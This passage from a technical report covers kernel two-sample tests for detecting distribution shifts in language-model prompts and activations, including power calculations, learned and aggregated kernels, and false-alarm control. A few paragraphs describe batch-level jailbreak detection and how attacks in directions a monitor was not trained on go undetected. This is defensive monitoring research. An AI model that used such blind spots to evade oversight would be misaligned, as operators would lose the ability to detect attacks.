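| Higgs | 5,000 | 0.699 | 0.659 | 1.000 |

The CIFAR-10.1 figure assumes that the signal-to-noise ratio grows in proportion to n, as it does for weak shifts, and that all 2,031 images go into the test. By these figures, learning the kernel is clearly better than fixing it on MNIST, about as good on CIFAR-10.1 and worse on Higgs. The Gaussian column still slightly overstates the fixed kernel's performance, because the kernel's bandwidth came from training data.

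Liu and colleagues also varied the kernel and the training objective separately. The table gives the average power over four datasets:

| Kernel | Trained to classify | Trained to maximise MMD | Trained for power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product of scores, f(x)·f(y) | 0.658 | 0.628 | 0.704 |
| Gaussian on learned features | 0.581 | 0.529 | 0.727 |
| Full deep kernel | 0.597 | 0.646 | 0.761 |

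Classifier accuracy averaged 0.553. The training objective mattered more than the form of the kernel. Training the full deep kernel on the power criterion instead of classification added 0.164, while replacing the product of scores with the full deep kernel added 0.057 when both were trained for power. A designer who already has a classifier test can therefore get much of the benefit by comparing average scores and changing the training objective.

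One of the four datasets consists of two Gaussian clusters in which the covariance of one pair of coordinates changes. With 4,000 points and 10 coordinates, the deep kernel's power was 0.659. Its power generally remained higher than that of the other tests when Liu and colleagues added coordinates at the same sample size, but activations have hundreds of times as many coordinates.

### When learning loses

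The simplest thing to learn is the direction of a mean shift, and for this case we can calculate exactly how many prompts the test needs. In the running example, with 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1 and Ψ² = 0.1, a test without a learned direction needs about 4,600 prompts per sample.

Suppose the tester uses m prompts per sample for training and another m for testing. The difference between the two training means is δ plus noise with variance 2/m in each coordinate, and the squared length of that noise is about 2d/m. The cosine of the angle between the estimated direction and the true one is therefore about

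c = Ψ/√(Ψ² + 2d/m).

Projecting the test points onto the estimated direction leaves a shift of length cΨ in one dimension, so the power is Φ(−z_α + cΨ√(m/2)). For a power of 0.8, the second term has to equal z_α + z_β = 2.487:

mΨ²/√(2mΨ² + 4d) = 2.487.

The solution is mΨ² ≈ 324.5, so m ≈ 3,245. The tester needs about 6,500 prompts per sample in total, 41% more than without learning.

Even with 3,245 training prompts per sample, the learned direction is poorly aligned with the true shift. The squared noise is 2.5 and the squared shift is 0.1, so the cosine between the two directions is only 0.195, and the learned direction captures less than 4% of the squared shift. If the tester also uses accuracy instead of average scores to evaluate the result, the total rises to about 8,200.

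Both tests check whether the differences yᵢ − xᵢ and yⱼ − xⱼ tend to point the same way. Without a split, all n²/2 pairs (i, j) contribute, but an even split leaves only the n²/4 pairs that join a training point to a test point. Halving the number of pairs multiplies the noise by √2, so detecting a weak shift takes √2 times as many samples, which is the extra 41%.

No other split avoids the loss. In this example the best training share is 49%, and training on 80% of the data would raise the total by about another quarter. A better learner can't avoid the loss in the worst case either, because of the lower bound for shifts in an unknown direction. Averaging over many random splits restores the missing pairs, but for this simple learner the average over all splits is the same as the test without learning.

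The advice to train on a shrinking share of the data applies to a different case, where the sample is large enough to learn the kernel well. For this linear learner, nΨ² would have to be far above 2d, which requires far more than 82,000 prompts per sample.

### When the shift is confined to a few coordinates

Now suppose the whole shift lies in one coordinate, and the tester knows this but not which coordinate it is. They can pick the coordinate that differs most between the training parts of the two samples and test only that one. This takes about 870 prompts per sample with an even split between training and testing, or about 680 with 70% used for training, compared with 4,600 for the joint test.

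But testing every coordinate with a Bonferroni correction takes only about 540, because it uses all the data. Most of the gain comes from knowing that few coordinates move, and a designer who can list the candidate directions doesn't need to learn one. Learning is more useful when the list is too long to write down but the learner favours the right kind of difference. Liu and colleagues' image kernels used convolutional networks, which detect local patterns, and this may explain their success on MNIST.

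Hu and Lin (2026), in *Neural Wasserstein Two-Sample Tests*, use half of the data to find one, five or ten directions along which the samples are furthest apart in Wasserstein distance. A penalty favours directions that use few coordinates. A neural network then learns a score that separates the projected samples, and the test compares average scores on the other half of the data. The method tries nine combinations of penalty and number of directions and uses the largest standardised result, with a threshold that accounts for trying all nine.

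They compared it with other tests on 250 points per sample, including the points for training:

| Change | Test | d = 60 | d = 200 | d = 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Means, mostly of the first coordinate | Learned projections | 0.910 | 0.832 | 0.676 |
| | Gaussian MMD | 0.912 | 0.608 | 0.342 |
| | Deep kernel | 0.380 | 0.192 | 0.118 |
| Variances, mostly of the first coordinate | Learned projections | 0.998 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
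| | Gaussian MMD | 0.958 | 0.140 | 0.068 |
| | Deep kernel | 0.878 | 0.066 | 0.078 |
| Shape of five coordinates | Learned projections | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| | Gaussian MMD | 0.996 | 0.144 | 0.076 |
| | Deep kernel | 0.998 | 0.566 | 0.088 |

For the change in means, the power formula with the correct covariance predicts power of 0.92, 0.63 and 0.37 for the Gaussian MMD, close to the observed values. It also predicts about 0.23 at d = 500 for a mean direction learned on half the data. The deep kernel reached only 0.118, so it lost more power than the split alone would explain, probably because a network with so many parameters fits the noise when trained on so few points.

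The learned projections did well because every change in these simulations favours them. This agrees with Hu and Lin's theory, in which the smallest difference that their guarantee covers grows at least as √d unless the number of coordinates used is limited. With a limit, it depends on that number and only logarithmically on d. They did not simulate a shift spread evenly over all the coordinates, where the √d lower bound applies and we expect their test to have less power than plain MMD.

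Splitting the data evenly between learning the kernel and testing worked best overall. Repeating the procedure with several random splits and combining the p-values raised power further, but using more than five splits added little. One variant of the test, which fixes the number of nonzero entries, gave false alarms in 7.0% of 500 runs on non-Gaussian data, slightly more than chance would explain for a test at the 5% level.

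### Training on archived examples

An operator does not need to split the new data if they can train the kernel on other data. They may have recorded an earlier incident, or may be able to write examples of the change they fear. They can train the kernel on those before monitoring starts and use every new prompt for the test.

In the running example, suppose the archive holds A prompts from a shifted period and A from normal traffic. The cosine formula applies with A in place of m, and the new test needs

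n ≈ 124·(1 + 2d/(AΨ²)) prompts per sample,

where 124 is the number for a known direction.

An archive of only the unusual prompts is far more useful than a mixed one. Suppose the shift arises because 1.6% of traffic comes from a group whose mean lies 20 standard deviations from normal. In a mixed archive, the normal prompts obscure the group's signal. With twenty labelled examples from the group and a large reference sample, the estimated direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.81 with the true one.

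| Source of the direction | Prompts per sample in the new test |
| --- | --- |
| Half of the new data | 6,500, including training |
| None (no learning) | 4,600 |
| Archive of 2,300 mixed prompts | 4,600 |
| Archive of 10,000 mixed prompts | 1,100 |
| Archive of 50,000 mixed prompts | 330 |
| 20 labelled examples of the unusual group | 190 |
| Exact direction | 124 |

The new shift doesn't have to match the archive closely. If the cosine between the trained direction and the new shift is c, the test needs 124/c² prompts, which is fewer than the test without learning needs whenever c is above about 0.16. For comparison, a random direction in 4,096 coordinates typically has a cosine of only 0.016. The trained test cannot detect a shift at right angles to the trained direction at any sample size, so the operator should also run a general test and split the significance level between the two.

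### Learned tests on embeddings and activations

Some learned tests train on all the monitored data and need no archive of shifts. In *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies*, Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues (2025) fit Gaussian bumps, five by default, to the logarithm of the ratio between the monitored and reference densities. The bumps start wide and narrow during training, and they repel one another so they settle on different regions where the samples disagree. To set the threshold, the method repeats the entire training on batches drawn only from trusted data, 300 times in the experiments. The threshold then accounts for overfitting, because the fit to an unchanged batch overfits just as much. This requires 300 extra training runs and a reference sample large enough to supply the batches.

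Grosso and colleagues mixed a language model's imitations of lines from Dante's *Divine Comedy* into batches of 1,000 lines, represented by 384-dimensional embeddings. With 5% imitations and a false-alarm rate of 5%, their test had almost full power, at least five times that of any alternative, including MMD combined over several bandwidths. Many of the highest-scoring lines began with the same phrase, which never occurs in the poem, so the imitations probably formed tight clusters, which suit narrow bumps. A change spread evenly over the text would be harder for this method to detect.

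*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, applies a similar approach to a language model's activations to detect batches that contain jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training. The authors argue for testing batches because persistent attackers can evade filters that inspect one prompt at a time. Their test adapts to the data but needs only an attack-free reference, and it returns features that locate the attack signal in activation space. According to the abstract, it detects attacks in a set of jailbreaks against Llama 3 significantly better than standard two-sample tests.

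The abstract also reports that the jailbreaks fall into two groups whose directions in activation space are nearly at right angles. A direction trained on archived examples from one group would therefore have almost no power against a batch that contained only the other. The training archive should cover both groups, and the monitor should keep a separate direction for each, because a later attack may resemble only one of them.

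## Combining several kernels without splitting the data

An operator with no archive of past shifts can adapt a test without setting aside prompts for training. They fix a short list of kernels in advance, run all of them on all the data, and correct for having several chances to raise a false alarm. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) lists this as one of three ways to avoid splitting the data, along with learning from separate data and adjusting the threshold to account for the choice of kernel.

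*Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting* (2020) takes the third route, choosing the kernel on the full data and adjusting the threshold for that choice. The adjustment requires a normally distributed statistic, which, according to *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023), restricts the method to the faster-to-compute form of MMD that uses each point only once. This restriction is severe in high dimension. In the running example, with 4,096 coordinates and Ψ² = 0.1, this form needs about 20 million prompts per sample instead of 4,600.

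### MMDAgg: a corrected threshold for each bandwidth

MMDAgg, proposed by Schrab and colleagues, uses the full MMD estimate with several bandwidths:

1. Choose the bandwidths without looking at which points belong to which sample.
2. Compute the MMD estimate at every bandwidth, for the real samples and for many reshuffles.
3. Pick a trial level u, and set each bandwidth's threshold so that a share u of its reshuffles reach it.
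4. Find the share of reshuffles that reach the threshold of at least one bandwidth. Raise u as far as possible while this share stays at or below α.
5. Raise an alarm if the real estimate reaches the threshold at any bandwidth.

The Bonferroni correction would divide α by the number of bandwidths, which is stricter than necessary when the same reshuffles tend to produce large statistics at different bandwidths. For example, suppose the reference sample is 0, 1, 2, 4 and the monitored sample is 3, 5, 6, 7, with α = 0.1 and bandwidths of 2 and 3 (the median pairwise distance). There are 35 distinct ways to divide the eight points into two groups of four.

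| Arrangement | MMD² at γ = 2 | MMD² at γ = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 against 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0.924 | 0.795 |
| 0, 1, 2, 4 against 3, 5, 6, 7 (the real samples) | 0.488 | 0.483 |
| Largest of the other 33 | 0.412 | 0.266 |

The real arrangement ranks second at both bandwidths, so each test has a p-value of 2/35, or 0.057. The Bonferroni threshold for each test is 0.05, so neither rejects the null hypothesis.

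MMDAgg can let up to three of the 35 arrangements trigger an alarm, because 4/35 would exceed 0.1. The same two arrangements rank highest at both bandwidths, so including the top two at each gives a total share of 2/35, or 0.057. Lowering the thresholds further would add two tied arrangements at each bandwidth, for a total of six, which is too many. The thresholds therefore stop at the top two, and the test raises an alarm because the observed arrangement is one of them.

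The bandwidths can have unequal shares of the false-alarm budget. *Adaptive test of independence based on HSIC measures* (2019), which aggregates kernels to test whether two variables are related, gives the mth choice a share of 6/(π²m²). The first gets 61%, the second 15% and the third 7%.

Aggregation can be well worth the extra prompts it may require in 4,096 coordinates. In the earlier example, where half the variances rose by 50% and half fell by 50%, the median bandwidth had 13% power and a bandwidth of 32 had 99%. Testing all four bandwidths with a Bonferroni correction still gives about 96% power. Against a mean shift, the same correction requires at most 24% more prompts. MMDAgg should need fewer extra prompts, because wide kernels give nearly proportional estimates that rise and fall together across reshuffles.

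### MMD-FUSE: one threshold for all kernels

MMD-FUSE, by Biggs and colleagues, merges the kernels into a single statistic before looking for a threshold. *Classical and quantum kernel fusion for two-sample testing* (2025) gives its basic form, and the normalised version divides each estimate by a scale Sₖ:

FUSE = (1/t) · log( average over kernels of exp(t · MMD²ₖ/Sₖ) ).

The test computes this number for the real samples and for every reshuffle, then calculates one p-value in the usual way. The setting t controls how much the largest estimate dominates the result. If three kernels give scaled estimates of 1, 2 and 5, the result is close to their average of 2.67 when t is near 0. It is 3.97 at t = 1 and 4.89 at t = 10.

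A plain maximum of the kernels' test statistics would grow as the designer added kernels, even irrelevant ones. The permutation threshold would grow too, so irrelevant kernels would reduce power without causing extra false alarms.

The scale matters more for activations. MMD-FUSE sets it to the square root of the average squared similarity. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) gives a formula for this average that includes only pairs within each sample and describes it as unaffected by reshuffling, but this is true only if the average also includes pairs across the samples.

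Even with all pairs included, this scale can distort the comparison between kernels in high dimension. In 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates, similarities at the median bandwidth are all close to 0.61, and the variation that matters to the test is about 1% of that. When the bandwidth is far too small, variation makes up nearly the whole scale. After scaling, the estimate from a useless narrow kernel then fluctuates over a hundred times as much as the estimate from the median one, and it can dominate the soft maximum. Dividing each estimate by its standard deviation across reshuffles would fix this. MMDAgg avoids the problem by giving each bandwidth its own threshold.

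### What "minimax up to a log-log factor" promises

The theory behind MMDAgg covers smooth probability densities that stay below a fixed height. The difference between the densities must belong to a Sobolev ball, which limits how much fine detail the difference can contain. As in the theory for data near a surface, β measures smoothness and Δ is the integrated squared difference between the densities, but here β can exceed 2.

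With N points in total, the smallest Δ that a test can reliably detect throughout this class is proportional to

N^(−4β/(4β+d)).

*Dimension-agnostic inference using cross U-statistics* (2020) cites a proof that this rate is minimax, meaning that no test can improve on it. A test with a single bandwidth can reach the rate only if β is known. MMDAgg doesn't need β, but its rate has N/log log N in place of N. The penalty is small, since log log N is 2.1 for 3,000 points and 2.6 for a million.

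In thousands of dimensions, this guarantee means little because even the best possible rate is very slow. With β = 2, detecting a Δ half as large takes about 4.8 times as many points in 10 coordinates and about 10¹⁵⁴ times as many in 4,096. A test can therefore be optimal in this sense and still have almost no power, at any realistic sample size, against the differences in the class that are hardest to detect. Mean shifts are much easier to detect, which is why a few thousand prompts can be enough.

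The theory is also not useful for choosing bandwidths in high dimensions. *Regularization vs. Convolution in Kernel-Based Hypothesis Testing* (Hagrass and Sriperumbudur, 2026) uses a grid whose smallest bandwidth is proportional to (log N/N)^(1/d). For 3,000 points and 4,096 coordinates, this factor is 0.9986, so apart from unspecified constants, the bandwidths in the grid differ by at most about 0.1%. A designer should instead choose the range using the spread of distances in the reference data and planted shifts.

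### Spectral regularisation

Changing the bandwidth is one way to make a kernel more sensitive to small-scale differences. Spectral regularisation instead keeps the same kernel and reweights its directions.

A kernel implicitly maps each point to a long list of features. Those features have principal directions, as ordinary coordinates do, and MMD² is a weighted sum of squared differences along them. The weight of each direction is its variance vᵢ, so a few high-variance directions can drown out the rest. Regularisation replaces the weight vᵢ with

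vᵢ/(vᵢ + λ),

where λ is a small positive number. Suppose three directions have variances of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.0001. Plain MMD gives the first 1,000 times the weight of the third. With λ = 0.001, the weights are 0.99, 0.91 and 0.09, a ratio of 11.

This is a partial form of whitening. If the kernel is the ordinary dot product, the directions are the principal components of the activations. Setting λ close to zero whitens the activations fully, as Hotelling's T² test does, while a very large λ gives the plain mean-difference test.

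Partial whitening works well in the earlier example of one coordinate with variance 900 and 4,095 with variance 1. With λ = 1 and known variances, detecting a shift outside the outlier coordinate takes about 4,600 prompts per sample, compared with 68,000 for the plain test. Detecting a shift of one standard deviation in the outlier takes about 230, which is half as many as when every coordinate is standardised but more than the 16 the plain test needs. Like whitening, regularisation loses power when the shift lies along the high-variance directions.

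The variances also have to be estimated from data. Hagrass and Sriperumbudur set aside part of both samples for this, so their regularised test doesn't avoid splitting altogether. A monitor can instead estimate the variances from archived reference prompts. The guarantee then holds only if the variance of the monitored data in every direction is at most a fixed multiple of the reference variance, and a new kind of prompt may violate this condition.

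The main result is that bandwidth and regularisation solve the same problem. A kernel responds more weakly to finer differences, and a test has to compensate for this down to the finest scale that matters. A smaller bandwidth extends the kernel's response to finer scales, while a smaller regularisation parameter λ amplifies its existing responses.

For a Laplace kernel (here using Euclidean distance), the response falls slowly enough for regularisation alone to reach the minimax rate. A Gaussian kernel's response falls so fast that the necessary λ is too small to use with variances estimated from a sample. Under this analysis, a Gaussian kernel therefore needs a varying bandwidth even with regularisation.

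Hagrass and Sriperumbudur recommend testing a grid of both settings with a Bonferroni correction. In theory, this adds only another log-log factor. But with split samples and a varying bandwidth, the optimal rate requires β above d/4, which is 1,024 for 4,096 coordinates. The case for regularising activations therefore depends on experiments rather than this theorem.

### Keeping only the leading directions

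In *Non-asymptotic two-sample kernel testing with the spectrally truncated normalized MMD*, Lacroix, Michel and colleagues (2026) keep the first T directions, weight them equally and drop the rest. In large samples, their statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with T degrees of freedom, so the test doesn't need reshuffling or a split. With 50 points per sample, the chi-squared threshold gave too many false alarms, especially in two dimensions. They therefore raise the threshold by up to a factor of two, depending on the estimated variances and the gaps between them. In their simulations, this controlled false alarms but slightly reduced power.

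The rule for choosing T is a problem for activations. It keeps a direction only if its variance and the gap to the next variance are large enough to estimate. In the simulations, T shrank as the number of coordinates rose and was very small at 100. With 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance, there are no gaps between the leading variances, so the rule keeps no directions and the test never reports a shift. If the activations had a few dominant directions, the rule would keep some, but the test would then miss any shift outside the directions kept, as it would after PCA.

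### Several methods on the same images

Santoro and Panaretos (2025), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests by Kernel Gaussian Embedding*, compared MMDAgg and regularised MMD with a new test. The new test summarises each sample by the mean and covariance of its kernel features, then measures a regularised KL divergence between Gaussians with those means and covariances. The table gives power at α = 0.05 for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-10.1:

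| Images per sample | Likelihood ratio | Regularised MMD | MMDAgg |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| 500 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 750 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.29 |

Each figure comes from 75 runs and has a margin of error of up to 0.10. The deep kernel of Liu and colleagues reached 0.744 on these datasets using about 2,000 images per sample, half of them for training. Regularised MMD did about as well with 1,000. The two studies may have prepared the images differently, but the gap in sample size is large.

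MMDAgg and regularised MMD both try several bandwidths, so the reweighting in regularised MMD probably explains most of the difference between them. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, which concentrates variance in a few directions, and regularisation corrects for this imbalance.

The thresholds in this experiment were looser than they should have been. The likelihood-ratio test tried 42 combinations of bandwidth and λ, so the Bonferroni threshold for each is a p-value of 0.0012. With 200 reshuffles, the smallest valid p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. Reaching 0.0012 takes at least 839 reshuffles. The observed false-alarm rates on these images were still between 0.01 and 0.07, probably because the 42 tests overlap so much.

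The advantage of regularisation disappeared when no direction dominated. Santoro and Panaretos also shifted two of 1,500 uncorrelated Gaussian coordinates by 1, with 100 points per sample. Power was 0.34 for the likelihood ratio, 0.29 for regularised MMD and 0.35 for MMDAgg. The power formula gives 0.57 for a single test at the median bandwidth, so all three lost power by being more flexible than this shift required.

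Comparing covariances as well as means helped when the variance of five coordinates tripled. With 1,000 coordinates, the likelihood-ratio test, which compares both, had a power of 0.98, compared with 0.26 for MMDAgg and 0.18 for regularised MMD. It also takes the most computation of the three, because the work for each reshuffle grows with the cube of the number of points.

### Counting nearest neighbours

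Nearest-neighbour tests have no bandwidth to choose. ASK-NN, the test by Zakharov and colleagues, pools both samples, finds the nearest neighbour of each reference point, and counts how many of those neighbours are also reference points. If the distribution has not shifted, the expected count is n₁(n₁ − 1)/(n₁ + n₂ − 1), where n₁ and n₂ are the two sample sizes. With 250 points in each sample, this is about 125. The test reports a shift when the count is too high. Its running time grew more slowly than MMD's, and it could handle larger samples than MMD before running out of GPU memory.

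Zakharov and colleagues tested it on Gaussian data with 250 points per sample and between 2 and 2,500 coordinates. In one experiment they shifted every coordinate by the same amount and kept the total length of the shift fixed as they added coordinates. MMD at the median bandwidth and Hotelling's test had the most power, followed by ASK-NN. A mean shift in high dimension changes all distances slightly, but a nearest neighbour reflects only the closest pair.

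In the other experiment, the monitored points had a larger variance in every coordinate. ASK-NN did best across the full range of dimensions and MMD came second. An older test by Henze, which counts same-sample neighbours in both samples, lost almost all its power.

That failure occurs because, in high dimension, the nearest neighbour of almost any point is a reference point when the monitored points are more spread out. The reference sample then contributes about 250 same-sample neighbours and the monitored sample about 0. Henze's test uses the total of 250, which is almost exactly the count expected by chance. ASK-NN uses only the reference sample's count, for which 250 is double the expected value.

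For the same geometric reason, ASK-NN can miss a shift that makes the monitored points less spread out, for example when automated traffic repeats similar prompts. The nearest neighbours of reference points are then mostly monitored points, so the count falls towards 0, while the test rejects only when the count is high. The experiments covered only increases in variance. Running the test in both directions, each at half the significance level, would cover increases and decreases.

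Zakharov and colleagues also applied the statistic to activations, with one vector per token. They compared the tokens of a prompt with those of the model's response and used the result as a score for hallucination, meaning content that the supplied text doesn't support. The table gives the AUC:

| Model and dataset | ASK-NN | MMD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B, MS MARCO | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Mistral-7B, news summaries | 0.62 | 0.60 |
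| Mistral-7B, CoQA | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, MS MARCO | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, news summaries | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, CoQA | 0.78 | 0.68 |

Only the last difference is clearly larger than the reported uncertainty. The results are limited evidence about a monitor's power, because an AUC measures how well a score ranks responses, and tokens from one text are not independent. But they suggest that local comparisons of activations can be at least as informative as a median-bandwidth kernel.

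### Choosing between a fixed, an aggregated and a learned kernel

The choice depends mainly on what the designer knows about the change before seeing the monitored sample:

| What the designer has | Kernel to use |
| --- | --- |
| Reason to expect a mean shift in an unknown direction | Fixed, at the median bandwidth |
| Examples that give the size of the change but not its direction | Fixed, with a bandwidth of about that size |
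| No clear idea of the kind of change | Aggregated, from the median bandwidth down to about a third of it |
| The same, with a few directions holding most of the variance | Aggregated over bandwidths and λ, with variances from archived reference prompts |
| Archived examples of the change | Learned on the archive, alongside an aggregated test |

In the last row, each test gets half the significance level.

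Splitting the new data to learn a kernel should be the last resort, because it leaves fewer prompts for the test and because a kernel trained on too few points overfits (*Meta Two-Sample Testing*, 2021). The designer can compare the learned kernel with the aggregated test by planting shifts in reference data and giving both methods the same total number of prompts. Unless the learned kernel clearly detects more of the shifts, the aggregated test is the better default.

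## Keeping the false-alarm rate correct

Most of the tests described so far get their thresholds by reshuffling, which is valid only if the points are exchangeable when nothing has changed. Points are exchangeable if reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. So are prompts drawn at random without replacement from one archive, even though they are not quite independent, because every order of the drawn prompts is equally likely.

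Live traffic is rarely exchangeable. Tokens and prompts arrive in related groups, and the mix of prompts changes with the hour and the customer. Even with exchangeable data, each daily repeat of the test adds another chance of a false alarm.

### Tokens from the same prompt

Tokens from the same prompt share its topic, language and style, so the activations from 100 prompts of 200 tokens each should not be treated as 20,000 independent points. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured the average dot product between standardised activations at two positions in the same text, for models from the Gemma 2, Llama-3, Qwen3 and Pythia families. Summed over distances, this correlation was larger in deeper layers. At long distances it levelled off above zero, and the remaining correlation survived when they shuffled the tokens within each text. This remaining correlation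 therefore comes from the text as a whole, and tokens in the same text are not independent however far apart they are.

If ρ is the average correlation between two tokens of the same prompt, then n prompts of T tokens each are worth only

nT / (1 + (T−1)ρ)

independent tokens when estimating a mean. The denominator is the factor by which correlation increases the variance of the average. Statisticians call it the design effect, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies it to test prompts written from shared templates. For 100 prompts of 200 tokens with ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 40.8, so the 20,000 tokens are worth about 490 independent ones. Doubling the length of every prompt would raise this only to 495.

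Correlation between tokens raises the false-alarm rate much more in high dimensions. The MMD estimate subtracts only the noise expected from independent tokens. Correlated tokens produce more noise than that, and the excess from each coordinate adds up. For d uncorrelated coordinates and a small ρ, the total is about √(d/2)·(T−1)ρ standard deviations of the reshuffled estimates. With 4,096 coordinates and 200-token prompts, ρ = 0.0002 raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 56%. At ρ = 0.2 the test raises an alarm practically every time. Collecting more prompts does not help, because n cancels out.

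The simplest remedy is to use one vector per prompt, which loses little statistical power. Averaging 200 tokens with ρ = 0.2 gives a vector with about a fifth of a single token's variance. For a shift that moves every token equally, 100 of these vectors carry as much information as the 490 independent tokens.

Prompts can be related too. Suppose 1,500 prompts come from 150 customers, ten from each, and two prompts from the same customer have a correlation of 0.05. Together they carry about as much information as 1,030 independent prompts, but with 4,096 coordinates, reshuffling individual prompts would still cause a false alarm nearly every time. The tester should instead reshuffle whole customers, keeping each customer's prompts together. The number of customers then limits how small the p-value can be, as the number of points did in the three-point example. If a customer appears in both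 samples, the tester can randomly swap that customer's reference prompts with their monitored ones.

What counts as one unit has to be chosen carefully. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats each evaluation prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one unit. In one measurement, treating the answers as independent would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold. *EpiKV* (2026) counts reasoning traces instead of tokens, which leaves at most 11 units for some datasets, too few to support a claim about individual layers.

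### The wild bootstrap

Some streams have no natural groups to reshuffle, because correlation fades gradually from one point to the next. Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton (2014), in *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests*, offer an alternative that leaves every point in place:

1. Draw a random weight W for each point, using the rule Wₜ = e^(−1/ℓ)·Wₜ₋₁ + √(1 − e^(−2/ℓ))·εₜ, where εₜ is a fresh standard normal number.
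2. Subtract the average weight within each sample.
3. Multiply each similarity by the weights of its two points, and compute the MMD estimate from the results.
4. Repeat many times, and raise an alarm if the original estimate exceeds 95% of the weighted ones.

The weights average to zero, which removes any real difference between the samples. Neighbouring points get similar weights, so their correlation adds to the simulated noise as it does to the real noise. ℓ determines how many positions this similarity spans.

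The table shows how often each method raised a false alarm at the 5% level. The chains come from a Gibbs sampler, an algorithm that generates each point from the one before.

| Data | Reshuffling | Wild bootstrap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two independent samples | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| One independent sample, one chain | 52.8% | 10.0% |
| Two chains | 68.0% | 11.0% |
| Synthetic sounds, 900 and 600 points | 99.5% | 11.4% |

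The wild bootstrap removes most of the excess false alarms, but the rate is still about twice what was intended. Its guarantee applies only to large samples, and the rate for the sounds was 14.5% when the test used a third as many points. A variant that skips step 2 came closer to the intended rate on the chains, at 5.2% and 6.0%, but it usually has less power.

The theory also requires the correlation to fade with distance, which it does not do within a prompt. If a tester concatenates many prompts, the correlation stops at the end of each one, so ℓ would have to be much longer than a prompt.

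Oblovatny, Kuleshova and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic distances-based hallucination detection in LLMs with RAG*, applied the wild bootstrap to language-model activations. Like Zakharov and colleagues, they scored each response for hallucination by comparing its tokens with those of the prompt, here using MMD. They took activations from up to six attention heads, the parts of a layer that combine information across tokens. The score was one minus the p-value, averaged over the heads. They computed the p-values with 2,048 draws of the bootstrap weights and ℓ = 1.

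On the question-answering dataset SQuAD, the wild bootstrap gave an AUC of 0.78 for LLaMA-2-7B, compared with 0.65 for reshuffling. Independent weights already gave 0.72 to 0.75, so correlated weights account for less than half of the gain. In the other eight comparisons, the wild bootstrap and reshuffling differed by at most 0.03. With ℓ = 1, weights five tokens apart have a correlation below 1%, so this setting probably corrects for only a small part of the dependence that Cagnetta and Acevedo measured. These AUCs also don't show whether the false-alarm rate was correct.

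### When ordinary traffic varies

If night-time prompts differ from daytime ones, a permutation test that compares last night's prompts with a full week of traffic will detect the difference and raise an alarm every night, even with one vector per prompt. Leong's test had the same problem when harmless prompts came from several sources.

A matched reference contains only prompts from similar conditions, so new prompts from 3 a.m. are compared with earlier prompts from 3 a.m. This makes the reference sample smaller. In the running example, the reference sample needs at least 2,300 prompts for 80% power, but a reference of 25,200 prompts spread evenly over the day has only 1,050 for each hour. The operator would need at least 55,000 in total to match by hour, and several times more to match by language as well.

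*Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) describes a test for changes that a chosen context, such as the hour, does not explain. The designer chooses a context that may change freely, and the reference does not have to be split into separate pieces. The test holds out a quarter of the monitored contexts. For each of these, it computes an MMD that gives most weight to points with similar contexts, then averages the MMDs.

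To set a threshold, the test fits a classifier that estimates how likely a point with a given context is to be a monitored one, then redraws each point's label with that probability. This preserves the link between context and sample, which plain reshuffling would break, making the threshold invalid. For example, if most night-time points are monitored ones, most night-time points are still labelled as monitored after the redraw.

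In simulations with one-dimensional data, even a slight narrowing of the context made conventional tests "wildly uncalibrated", while the context-aware test kept its false-alarm rate correct. It also had more power than a test on a matched subsample. In an experiment with six groups of ImageNet photographs, the context was the class that a model predicted. Matched subsampling no longer controlled false alarms, because it had to estimate a density in six dimensions. The context-aware test still controlled them, and it was more powerful than ordinary MMD when only one or two groups had changed.

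The method needs reference points for every context in the monitored sample, so it cannot test the first prompts in a new language. It also discounts any shift that the context explains. If the context includes language, a wave of attacks in Thai can look partly like an acceptable rise in Thai traffic. Designers should therefore choose contexts narrowly and monitor them with a separate test.

The other approach is to calibrate the threshold on days the operator trusts to be quiet. The operator computes the MMD between the reference and each of these days, and raises an alarm only if today's value is among the largest. This test treats days, rather than prompts, as exchangeable. It needs at least 19 quiet days for an alarm at the 5% level and at least 99 for one at the 1% level.

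This threshold reduces power whenever ordinary days differ. Suppose each day's mean differs from the reference mean by a random amount along one direction, and the squared difference averages 0.1 (in units of one coordinate's variance). With 4,600 prompts per sample, a permutation test would raise a false alarm on nearly half of ordinary days. A threshold calibrated on those days brings the rate back to 5%, but detecting a shift in some other direction with 80% power then requires a Ψ² of about 0.39, compared with 0.1 if all days were alike. Even an unlimited number of prompts would lower this only to about 0.38, because more prompts within a day do not average out the variation between days. Removing the direction of daily variation from the activations would restore most of the lost power.

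### Testing every day

Thirty independent daily tests at the 5% level have a 79% chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of at least one false alarm. If the tests share a reference sample, they are not independent, and an unrepresentative reference can cause alarms on several days in a row. The average number of false alarms is still 1.5 a month.

A Bonferroni correction tests each day at level 0.05/30, or 1/600. In the running example, keeping the same power then requires about 50% more prompts per day. The correction also covers only those 30 days, so the operator has to choose the number of tests in advance.

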